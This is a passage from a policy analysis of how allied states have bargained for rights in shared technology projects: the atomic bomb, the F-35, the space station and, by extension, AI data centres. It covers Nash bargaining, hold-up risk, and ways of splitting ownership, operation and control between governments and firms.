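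Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which barred officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons and materials with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement. Churchill later told Parliament that the agreement had been too secret to reveal, so the question of ratifying it had not arisen in either country (Hansard, 1954). According to the treaty record for UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), the agreement took effect the day it was signed, but Britain did not officially publish it until 1954.

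Churchill also said McMahon had told him there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement. This is one man's report of a private conversation, and there is evidence against it. When leading senators learned of the consent clause in 1947, they were angry that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons and wanted it removed.

In January 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada reached an informal understanding called the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have all the Congolese ore mined in 1948 and 1949. In exchange, it received information in nine areas, but nothing on weapon design. Britain's entitlement to half of the ore seems to have been its strongest source of leverage, because the United States still needed uranium but no longer needed British physicists.

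Britain had already decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested it in October 1952. Ten years after the Quebec Agreement, Britain had a bomb and a little American information, but no say over how the United States used its own bombs. The British bomb was also out of date, because the United States had tested a far more powerful hydrogen device four weeks after the British test.

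Britain and the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation in 1958. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington. Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" themselves, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, and it is still in force.

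Britain's wartime contribution gave it lasting influence only indirectly. The written rights lasted less than five years, and its veto applied only once, in July 1945, when its representative consented to the use of the bomb against Japan without trying to shape the decision. However, the agreement let British scientists work at Los Alamos, and what they learned there helped Britain build the bomb that later made it worth cooperating with. A bomb alone was not enough to secure cooperation. France tested one in 1960 but received no comparable agreement, partly because its relations with Washington were much cooler.

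The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. A British bomb could still deter an enemy in 1952, although the American original was seven years old. An AI model that matches the frontier of seven years ago would be of little use, so a partner cut off from frontier AI could not wait twelve years, as Britain did from 1946 to 1958. Partners in AI would also find it harder to learn the technology. British physicists brought their knowledge home, but a state that hosts a data centre or helps to pay for one learns little about training models. It would need to place its own researchers inside the developer, and the developer, a private company, would have to agree.

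### The F-35 fighter

Eight allied states joined as partners in the development phase of the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter. Its main contractor is the American company Lockheed Martin. Unlike Britain in 1943, the partners had published reports and detailed agreements to rely on. The table uses figures from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) by GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

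| Partner | Level | Money pledged ($ million) | Share of development cost | Posts in programme office | Planned aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | I | 2,056 | 6.2% | 10 | 150 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1% | 5 | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4% | 3 | 85 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5% | 1 | 100 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4% | 1 | 100 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4% | 1 | 48 |
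| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3% | 1 | 48 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3% | 1 | 60 |
| All partners | | 4,535 | 13.7% | 23 | 722 |

Some partners also contributed in kind. Denmark, for instance, lent an F-16 for flight tests.

Each post in the programme office cost Britain and Italy about $206 million, the Netherlands $267 million, and the Level III partners between $100 million and $175 million. The cheapest posts brought the least influence. A Level III partner could see most of the programme's unclassified documents but had no direct vote on what the aircraft should be able to do. Britain helped set those requirements and took part in choosing the main contractor. It could also use the project's data to design, build and maintain any version of the aircraft, while Level III partners could use it only for work on the project.

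Washington asked Britain for about 10% of the development cost, or $2.5 billion, which Britain could not afford. It accepted $2.056 billion and obtained concessions on sales to third countries and the disposal of equipment. Because Britain signed first, American negotiators then lowered the targets for all the other partners in proportion. A first partner may be able to get such a discount because the lead state wants others to follow.

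The partners were also protected against rising development costs. The United States could not increase their contributions without their consent, and they paid nothing extra when the estimate for the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion. They still faced higher prices when they bought aircraft, and GAO noted that they had less control than the United States over decisions to delay production or cut capabilities.

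#### How much the development cost

Belfield uses the F-35 programme as a model for a joint AI project among American allies and gives the F-35's "initial R&D cost" as $400 billion, which is close to the cost of acquiring the whole American fleet. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) puts total acquisition at $428.4 billion, of which $57.3 billion was for developing the original aircraft and $10.6 billion for developing a later upgrade. Most of the rest was for buying 2,470 aircraft. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) puts the total at $397.8 billion, including $56.6 billion for original development and $13.5 billion for the upgrade.

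Original development therefore cost about a seventh of Belfield's figure. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $57 billion would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and $400 billion for more than ten. The allies' $4.5 billion was a noticeable share of the development bill but would be about 1% of $400 billion, so a similar sum would buy much less influence in an AI project on the scale Belfield has in mind.

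#### Industrial work and software

Older joint weapons programmes often guaranteed each country work in proportion to its payment. The F-35 programme instead asked companies to compete for contracts, to keep costs down. Several partner countries told the US Government Accountability Office that they would struggle to keep political support at home unless their companies won contracts worth about as much as the country had paid in. Lockheed Martin therefore signed side agreements with some governments and suppliers about the contracts they could bid for, and in at least one case it promised work in advance. Most partners could leave the development phase if they were dissatisfied with their companies' share of the work.

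Britain benefited from competition for work on the F-35. Its companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value, more than twice Britain's share of the original development cost. Rolls-Royce supplies the lift system that lets one version, the F-35B, land vertically. The US Marine Corps flies that version, so excluding Britain would harm an American service as well.

Even so, Britain did not get all the access it wanted to the aircraft's software and technology. It asked for enough to operate and upgrade its fleet independently, and in March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft without it. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced in May that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed the production agreement in December. In 2009, however, an American programme official said that no partner would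 receive the source code. Britain prepares its own mission data, the files that help the aircraft to recognise threats, but at a laboratory on an American base in Florida.

Britain's threat to withdraw was not very strong, because it was designing two aircraft carriers around the F-35B. The US government also had trouble getting data from the contractor, Lockheed Martin. GAO found that a simulator the US Navy was building to test the aircraft was three years late, partly because the company had claimed some of the necessary data as its intellectual property. A promise from the lead state may thus be worth less than it seems if a company holds the information.

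#### Turkey's removal

Turkey had pledged $175 million to develop the F-35 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. It signed the production agreement in 2007, and its companies became suppliers. In 2017 it agreed to buy the Russian S-400 air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35. In June 2019 they threatened to stop training Turkish personnel, though an official quoted by the US Department of Defense (2019) said that the steps being taken could all be reversed. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July, and the United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later. The Turkish Foreign Ministry complained in its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) that its proposal for a working group with NATO on the security concerns had gone unanswered.

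Turkey's role as a supplier seemed to give it some protection. *F-35 PEO* (Katz and Bertuca, 2019) reported the programme office's warning that parts would start to run short within three months of a Turkish exit, and that 50 to 75 aircraft would be late over two years. Turkish companies made 1,005 parts and were the only suppliers of some.

Washington avoided much of this disruption by removing Turkey in stages. It immediately refused to deliver Turkey's aircraft but planned to keep accepting Turkish parts for aircraft due for delivery through 2022. According to GAO, the programme had found new suppliers for every part by December 2019, though production of about 15 parts still had to increase. Lockheed Martin expected new suppliers to need more than a year to get ready. A year later, GAO reported that 95% of the replacement airframe parts and 76% of the engine parts had passed the required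 checks.

According to Breaking Defense (2019), the Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on moving Turkey's work elsewhere. The programme later estimated that setting up new suppliers would cost $108 million, but it had not yet negotiated prices. The two estimates may not cover the same expenses. Even $600 million is about 0.14% of the programme's acquisition cost, while Turkey stood to lose $9 billion of work.

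Turkish companies were easier to replace than the number of parts they made suggests, because Lockheed Martin and the engine maker controlled the overall design. GAO had already reported in 2003 that Lockheed Martin expected countries with less developed aerospace industries mostly to make parts to others' drawings or act as second suppliers. Another factory can take over such work once it has the drawings and passes inspection, whereas Rolls-Royce's lift system would be much harder to replace.

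Turkey's agreement did not keep it in the F-35 programme. In 2021 the United States and the seven remaining partners replaced the production agreement with one that left Turkey out. Janes reported that the US Air Force took over some of the aircraft meant for Turkey, and six others are still in storage. Congress also passed a law barring any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400. Congressman Ted Lieu's office cited the law when publicising a letter against Turkey's readmission.

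On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey would get the F-35 because it was giving up its Russian S-400 system, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey* (2026). Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reported that American officials still have to verify the transfer and that Russia says its approval is necessary. Turkey wants at least 40 aircraft, but it may return only as a customer, because other companies now make the parts it used to supply.

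The F-35 is a better guide to AI than the atomic bomb in one respect, because a private company stands between the governments. But Lockheed Martin needed foreign governments as customers, and the partners planned to buy 23% of the aircraft. AI developers have many private customers and depend less on any one government. Access to AI is also easier to end. A company can immediately close an account to a model it runs on its own servers, while an ally that already has aircraft can fly them for a while without American help.

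### The International Space Station

Canada's part in the space station was small but much better protected. In 1998 the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed an agreement on building and using the station. Canada promised robotic equipment, including a 17-metre arm called Canadarm2. Since the arm arrived in 2001, operators have used it to help assemble the station, move equipment and astronauts, and catch arriving cargo ships.

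The agreements turned this contribution into a percentage. Russia kept the use of its own part of the station, and the other partners divided the rest:

| Partner | Share of use outside the Russian part |
|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% |
| Japan | 12.8% |
| Europe | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% |

Canada has no laboratory on the station, so it receives 2.3% of the research space in the American, European and Japanese ones. Japan, for example, keeps 51% of its laboratory, the United States gets 46.7% and Canada gets 2.3%. The same percentage applies to shared resources such as electricity and astronauts' working time, and to flights for Canadian astronauts. Canada has to keep paying for its share by covering 2.3% of the common operating costs.

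A small percentage can take years to add up to a flight. If the non-Russian partners send eight astronauts a year on long missions, Canada earns

8 × 0.023 = 0.184 places a year,

or one place about every five and a half years. With six astronauts a year, it would wait just over seven years. Canadians in fact began long missions in 2009, 2012 and 2018. Ten years after signing, Canada still had its 2.3%, and the first of these astronauts was about to fly.

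A partner's share could change with its contribution. A 1988 agreement gave Canada 3%, but its government reduced its commitment in the 1990s to save money. The 1998 agreement therefore lowered Canada's share, though Canada remained a partner.

The United States also protected itself. Any partner may leave with a year's notice, but if Canada leaves, it must ensure that the Americans can keep using the Canadian equipment, and supply the necessary drawings, software and spare parts. Canada therefore cannot stop the station by withdrawing the arm. This clause reduced Canada's leverage, but it probably also made the United States more willing to rely on a foreign supplier for such important equipment.

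Canada has since used its expertise to obtain a Canadian place on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon. In return, it offered a third robotic arm for Gateway, a planned station near the Moon. In 2025, the White House proposed cancelling Gateway. A partner that builds equipment for one project runs this risk, though Canada's engineers could use their skills elsewhere.

A percentage of use would suit computing well, because operators can divide chip time more finely than astronaut flights. But a space station lasts for decades, while AI chips may be worth replacing after a few years, so a state with 2.3% of one data centre would need a share of each new generation of chips to keep up. The lead state would also want more control over how a partner uses its share, because a government could use frontier AI for espionage or cyberattacks, whereas the station's partners had little reason to fear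 that a Canadian experiment would threaten their security.

### What separated lasting rights from lost ones

| Partner | What it gave | Right in writing | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | Early research and scientists | Consent to use; exchange of information (1943) | Own bomb, but no right of consent |
| Belgium, atomic bomb | Congolese ore | Equitable part in commercial energy (1944) | Extra payments; civil agreement a year later |
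| Britain, F-35 | $2 billion and major suppliers | Use of data; voice in requirements (2001) | Still a partner, without source code |
| Turkey, F-35 | $175 million and parts | Place in production (2007) | Still a partner; removed two years later |
| Canada, space station | Robotic equipment | 2.3% of use and flights (1998) | The same 2.3% |

Most of these results depended on whether the larger partner still needed what the smaller one contributed. The station's crews still needed the Canadian arm after its delivery, and the Marine Corps still needs British lift systems. But the United States could do without British physicists once it had the bomb, and it could replace Turkish parts in about three years. Turkey's case also shows that ten years of good treatment are little proof that a partner's rights are secure, since a partner can keep them that long simply because nobody has had a reason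 to take them away.

For AI, this favours a state that supplies something developers must keep using, such as maintenance for lithography machines, over one that makes a single payment towards a data centre.

A ratified agreement helps smaller partners, but only to a limited extent. The Quebec Agreement was secret, so Congress could destroy Britain's rights without knowing it. The space station agreement was public, and Congress knew about the foreign partners when it voted on the money. In June 1993 the station survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. The American government treated the station's 1998 agreement as an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's consent, so a formal treaty was not essential.

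Even a treaty would not have fully protected Britain, because American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. Turkey had a signed agreement that everyone knew about, and the other members replaced that agreement. A public text can make a breach visible and give legislators a reason to hesitate, and it does this better if it is precise. Canada can calculate whether it has received 2.3% of crew time, whereas Britain and the United States could argue for years about what "full collaboration" meant.

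A smaller partner's own capability matters most when a written agreement fails. Britain's weapons programme gave it something to fall back on and later helped it resume cooperation. Canada's Chalk River laboratory outlasted the country's uranium contracts with the United States. The European Union built its Galileo navigation satellites partly to avoid depending on the American GPS. Turkey's parts makers, by contrast, had no comparable fighter to offer when their government lost access to the F-35.

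Few states could build a frontier AI developer as a fallback, and Britain's experience does not mean they should try. A more realistic equivalent is to have enough chips and trained staff to run open-weight models for essential services. These would not replace the most capable systems, but they would keep hospitals and tax offices working during a dispute, so the lead would have less to gain from threatening to cut off access to frontier models. They might not win back that access once it was lost. The United States restored cooperation with Britain because British weapons were useful to it, and a fallback that only keeps services running gives the lead no such reason.

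## Bargaining with the lead state and the firm

A smaller partner can bargain with a contribution that is hard to replace, but how much it gets in return depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. A government that urgently needs frontier models may accept poor terms even if it offers an excellent site, and a developer with several other sites available has little reason to offer better terms.

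### How outside options divide the gain

Economists often start from a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When both sides have equal bargaining strength and can divide the value freely, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

partner's share = partner's option + ½ × (joint value − lead's option − partner's option)

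Suppose a data centre partnership would be worth 100. The lead could get 60 by building elsewhere, and the partner could get only 5 from other uses of its land and power. The surplus from working together is 35. If they split it equally, the partner gets 5 + 17.5 = 22.5. The table shows the results for other outside options.

| Case | Lead's option | Partner's option | Surplus | Partner gets | Lead gets |
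|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 5 | 35 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Partner finds a better alternative | 60 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Lead's alternative gets worse | 40 | 5 | 55 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| Both changes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The partner's share also equals half of (100 + its own option − the lead's option), so the partner gains half a point for each point it adds to its own option or takes off the lead's.

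A host state can improve its alternatives to a deal by courting several firms. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anton Leicht gave the example of Stargate Norway, a planned data centre that became mainly a Microsoft project after OpenAI partly withdrew. Pooling with other states weakens the lead state's alternatives by removing sites or suppliers it could otherwise turn to. Being able to withhold something the lead state already uses has the same effect, because the lead state would then lose more than the new deal if negotiations failed.

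A host can also increase the joint value, for instance by building quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If a host could open such a site a year earlier than an otherwise equal next-best location, half of that gain would be about $250 million. But the United States and the United Arab Emirates top Carnegie's ranking largely because big projects move fastest there, so many hosts would be slower than the firm's alternative. Local politics could change this. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), and each site lost at home makes foreign ones more attractive.

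Nash's rule may give too much weight to alternatives that nobody would take. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option, meaning one that ends the talks, affects the deal only if a party would really leave for it. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* describes their result as close to a Nash split in which each side gets at least the value of its outside option.

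This approach changes the result in the invented case. If neither side earns anything while talks continue, the two would split the 100 equally, but the lead can get 60 elsewhere and would refuse 50, so the lead gets 60 and the partner gets 40. Raising the partner's option from 5 to 20 changes nothing, because 40 is still better. Lowering the lead's option to 40 gives the partner 50. In their experiment, this approach predicted the outcomes well compared with the usual one.

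A rival offer that a government would never accept may therefore gain it little. An alternative it can use during the talks, such as an open-weight model already running in its ministries, helps more because the government then does not have to settle quickly. Under both approaches, a partner also gains by making the lead state's alternative worse, at least until the lead would no longer walk away.

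### Power after the data centre is built

A firm can choose among countries before it builds, but it cannot move the building afterwards. The economist Raymond Vernon built a theory on this in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and colleagues (2005), in *From the obsolescing bargain to the political bargaining model*, explain that the first agreement favours the company, whose assets then become hostages. The host can raise taxes, add conditions or expropriate the plant. Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain". It is a form of hold-up, in which one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take back.

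The theory fitted the nationalisation of foreign-owned mines and oil fields in developing countries in the 1970s, but did much worse when researchers tested it on manufacturing and on richer host countries. Eden and colleagues report that companies usually kept enough bargaining power to prevent such treatment, so the bargains "seldom obsolesced".

AI data centres fit this pattern only partly. The land, buildings and utility works stay in the host country, but they make up less than a third of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. The rest, $26 billion of servers and networks by Epoch AI's estimate, ages quickly. If this equipment lasts five years and loses value evenly, the firm has $15.6 billion of it at stake after two years and $5.2 billion after four. The host then needs the firm to pay for a new generation of chips, and the firm can refuse or ask for better terms. The host of a copper mine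 might not face that problem for decades.

A host would also struggle to run a data centre it had seized. It would be limited to open-weight models and would need American licences for replacement chips. Those licences can be slow even for a friendly buyer. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia was still waiting for final approval of its chip purchases months after a visit by President Trump.

A host could still cause serious disruption by cutting off power. Brookings warns that host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions, because moving the computing elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The danger to the lead state is greatest if one country hosts a large share of its capacity, though Brookings thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking is in Taiwan. Training can happen almost anywhere, but data centres that answer requests from nearby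 users are harder to move, since distance slows the replies.

The host's power to interrupt service is better suited to enforcing an existing agreement than to extracting a new one, because if the host makes large demands after construction, the firm can put its next chips in another country. The host can avoid this by obtaining its main concessions before the firm builds.

Hosting may also bring security benefits that a government could not easily buy. Brookings notes that a concentration of American training clusters abroad could lead Washington to make new commitments to defend them. For a Gulf state, such a commitment might be worth more than the rent, although hosting also makes the state a more likely target. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

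### Specialising, aligning, sharing and hedging

Chatham House describes four paths for states that cannot lead in AI. Each changes the bargain in a different way.

| Path | Main effect on the bargain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | Makes the lead's alternative worse | Nobody knows which niches will matter in the 2030s |
| Align with one superpower | Raises the joint value, because the lead can trust the partner with more | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
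| Share resources with other states | Takes away some of the lead's alternatives | Members must trust one another and enforce discipline |
| Hedge between several suppliers | Improves the partner's own alternative | Integration is costly, and each supplier may become suspicious |

A state that aligns gives up some of its outside options, so it needs to secure concessions first. Chatham House therefore advises governments to use their energy, location or market access as leverage when they align, and to put in writing when either side may suspend the arrangement. Hedging suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise to combine different systems and face no immediate existential threat. Chatham House recommends that they set money aside and agree contracts with replacement suppliers in advance. Without this preparation, a threat to switch may not be credible.

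Leicht favours specialising in industries that he expects to become more valuable as AI gets cheaper, such as advanced manufacturing. Washington has less reason to retaliate against this strategy than against a threat, since specialising increases the joint value of the partnership. A country would also keep its stronger industry if AI proved disappointing. The risk is that the strategy takes too long. Factories take years to modernise, and Leicht said in the interview that he had expected at least another year to arrange access deals before Washington began considering export controls on models.

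Brookings emphasizes collective action more. Its paper on middle powers proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly commit part of their public purchasing to suppliers they can control, starting with fields such as telecommunications, robotics and defence. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services, 200 times the €10 billion of public money offered for AI gigafactories. Guaranteed customers could help these countries build alternatives to American products, and the lead state's firms would have more business to lose.

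Holding a coalition together would be difficult. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that export controls are a national responsibility under EU law and that Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to hesitate because they still think their own relationships with Washington serve them well.

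Smaller groups may find it easier to cooperate. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of light-based components for AI chips, which draw on specialised companies from France, Israel, Sweden and the United States. That group could gain by working together but would have little leverage over Washington, because one of its essential members is American.

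The most ambitious alternative is for allies to build a frontier model themselves. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls for the EU to bring middle powers together to develop frontier AI. Leicht puts the cost of a competitive project at about $500 billion over four years, and thinks it would rise by at least $100 billion if governments took six months to approve it. The project would also need around three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding assistants, so the allies would still depend on the country they were bargaining with.

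### China as an alternative

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers need a credible alternative to dependence on the United States and that only China could provide one. Under its proposal, allies would first offer to help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what most politicians would consider today.

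It also raises the concern that the United States might stop needing allies once it had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To guard against this, allies could demand "kill switches" that let them disable American data centres if Washington cut off their access. This would make the American promise of access more believable, but it would also let foreign governments destroy some of the country's most valuable assets. Washington seems unlikely to agree while it still has other ways to obtain chips.

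China's weakness is computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, in October 2026 it had Chinese-designed chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s, and remote access to almost another million in South-East Asia. The United States had at least 30 million. China would therefore struggle to replace American inference for several large economies, even if it wanted to.

China's models are a better alternative than its chips. ORF Middle East considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of leading American ones. A partner can run them on hardware it already owns. They are less useful to a government that needs the best available system to defend against cyberattacks.

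Beijing could also restrict access. China has repeatedly restricted exports of critical minerals to pressure other countries, as Lawfare notes, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already released as open source. A state could thus keep using models it had downloaded, but it would have no guarantee of getting later ones. Allies that moved to Chinese suppliers would still depend on a foreign government.

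Some countries are trying to work with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization three weeks later. Boston 25 News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports that Kazakhstan also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia this year. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom has an agreement with Nvidia for advanced chips. The State Department has since publicly repeated the draft letter's objection to competing initiatives, but it is too early to tell whether Washington will act on that objection.

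In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls technologically capable states that can work with both superpowers "technological swing states". South Korea is the clearest example of such a state making a material gain. It depends on the United States for security but sent more than half its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. After Washington tightened chip controls in 2022 and 2023, Seoul avoided committing fully to either side and obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix supply American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment.

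Tran attributes the waivers to hedging, since harsher treatment might have pushed South Korea towards China. But American companies also needed Korean memory, so it is unclear from this case how much the hedging itself achieved. The waivers were also fragile, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran's other examples, Singapore and India, gained influence mainly over standards and the wording of international agreements, which a superpower can concede more easily than chips or models.

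How long such a position lasts depends partly on the superpowers. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht argued that middle powers could buy from both superpowers if AI remained mostly a commercial product, but would need to choose a patron if the superpowers treated it as a weapon. Washington's recent conduct suggests that it is starting to treat the most capable models as weapons, while ordinary business software may remain a commercial product.

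### Whether a threat to withhold is credible

A threat to withhold supplies improves a partner's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the lead more than the partner. Suppose in the invented case a threat lowers the lead's option from 60 to 40, but American retaliation would lower the partner's from 5 to −15. The partner's share is then half of (100 − 15 − 40), or 22.5, the same as before the threat.

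Retaliation could come in areas unrelated to AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and sees no AI policy that would protect European states against such pressure. Britain has already experienced a mild form of it. After it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States that included data centres, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, adds that American companies can withhold services that armies use. In 2026, for example, Planet Labs stopped the general release of satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request.

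Washington could also retaliate within AI. Brookings thinks it might attach conditions to chip licences or tighten the rules on cloud contracts, even if middle powers only tried to build some capacity of their own. Brookings therefore advises them to stockpile chips and stay able to move their work between suppliers. Leicht is more open than Brookings to using lithography and memory as leverage, at least for a coalition building its own model. The members would keep supplying chipmaking equipment exclusively to the American side, but would ask for some of the finished chips in return and threaten to reduce supply if refused.

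The firms that would have to stop deliveries have their own interests. ASML earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue in Europe, according to Casteels, and sells almost entirely to Asia and the United States. It also develops and builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the Netherlands banned sales to American chipmakers, ASML would lose important customers and could have a reason to move work abroad. Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that some European officials and executives already fear American pressure on ASML to shift business to the United States. If ASML did so, the lead state's outside option would improve permanently.

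The Netherlands has never restrained ASML on its own initiative. Casteels traces its restrictions on sales to China in 2019 and 2023 to American pressure. Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act has so far consisted of lobbying and public criticism. Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters. Standing beside him, French president Emmanuel Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member faces economic pressure. Neither threatened to stop supplying American chipmakers. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns that accepting further American controls also carries a risk, because Beijing could retaliate.

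This record suggests that one ally acting alone could not credibly threaten a complete cut-off. A more believable threat would be limited and easy to reverse, such as giving other customers priority for new machines. The threat would be stronger if Japan and South Korea joined, because Washington would then have fewer other suppliers and would find it harder to punish them all.

### When a firm sides with the host

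A host can also use firms to put pressure on Washington. Leicht recommends making agreements directly with AI developers, partly because they urgently need computing capacity and partly because deals with the US government can become entangled in other disputes. A developer that has promised a country access in exchange for a data centre would lose money, and perhaps the site, if Washington made it break the promise, so it would have a reason to lobby for an exception. Nvidia might lobby too, since it prefers having many customers to depending on a few.

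Forethought adds that data centres abroad would strengthen AI companies in disputes with the US government. The companies can also argue that foreign sites serve American policy. CNAS (2025), for example, contends that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will greatly influence the rules for its use.

Washington lifted the restrictions in its June 2026 order against Anthropic after nearly three weeks, following negotiations with the company, and foreign customers regained access. This suggests that a firm's bargaining can help its foreign customers, but Anthropic's foreign business may also have helped cause the order. 80,000 Hours cites a *Wired* report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving its Mythos model to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China.

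Leicht considers the episode a poor test of promises to treat allies equally, because American customers lost access too. But Brookings explains that the order barred only foreign nationals, and that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A company able to check could have cut off only its foreign customers. It would then have lost less money and had less reason to press for a quick end to the order.

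Leicht expects lobbying to work best for models already on general sale in the United States, because security objections to those models are weaker. For more sensitive models, he thinks a host's companies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. A state that uses its ties to China as leverage may therefore make it harder for a friendly firm to obtain the most capable models on its behalf.

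A firm's support also lasts only as long as the site suits it. OpenAI backed away from its Stargate project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A host country has more protection if several companies have invested in it, especially if at least one has good relations with the administration in Washington.

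## Dividing responsibilities between governments and firms

After a host government, a lead government and a firm agree on a price, they still have to decide who does what. They do this in a split-responsibility arrangement, which assigns funding, ownership, building, operation, security and control to different governments and firms. A party that holds one of these responsibilities does not automatically hold the others.

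### Ten decisions

The party that funds a project may not own it, and the land, building, power connection and servers can each have a different owner. The builder needs permits and a grid connection, which often only the host can provide. The operator keeps the machines running day to day.

Securing the site involves several organisations, because guards, software engineers and counter-intelligence officers rarely work for the same employer. The parties must also decide who allocates computing capacity when there are too few chips for everyone's work. The lead state will care especially about who holds the model weights. Another party may set the rules of use, such as a ban on cyberattacks.

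The remaining questions are who bears losses and who may end the arrangement. The parties should agree in advance who will keep the chips after it ends and who will confirm that no copy of the model weights remains on them.

### Five forms

Governments rarely make all ten decisions from scratch. They usually start from one of five forms.

Under a purchase contract, a government buys computing time or access to a model from a firm that owns and runs everything. This arrangement is quick to set up and easy to leave, but the government gets only what the contract lists.

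A government can also own a laboratory and hire a contractor to operate it. For example, the US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a private partner runs it. The government funds the laboratory and can change the operator without moving the laboratory. The contractor risks little of its own money.

A concession gives a firm the right to build and run a facility for a fixed period and earn money from it, after which the facility passes to the state. Governments often use concessions for toll roads and ports. Concessions suit a data centre's building and power connection better than its chips, because at the end of a 25-year concession the state would inherit obsolete servers unless the contract required the firm to replace them.

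In a joint venture, governments and firms own shares in a new company and appoint its directors. But directors have to act in the company's interests. *Governance*, a page by the British-registered uranium company Urenco, cites the UK law that requires directors to promote the company's success for its shareholders. A government that relies on a board seat to protect national security may therefore find that its director cannot put security first.

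Governments can solve this by putting their security powers in a treaty and leaving the business to a company.

| Form | Owner | Operator | Likely holder of weights | Government's main power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Firm | Firm | Firm | Refuse to renew |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Government | Firm | Government | Replace the operator |
| Concession | Firm, until handover | Firm | Firm | Enforce the licence |
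| Joint venture | Joint company | Joint company | Whoever the founding agreement names | Vote its shares |
| Treaty plus company | Company | Company | Company, under the governments' rules | Give binding orders |

The owner usually bears commercial losses, but a government that has promised to buy a certain amount of computing capacity must pay even if it no longer needs the capacity.

### Urenco

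Urenco has worked under a treaty for more than fifty years. It enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which raises the proportion of uranium-235. The same type of centrifuge can make both the lightly enriched uranium that power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that bombs need. Governments therefore want to control who learns how the centrifuges work, while customers want a reliable supplier.

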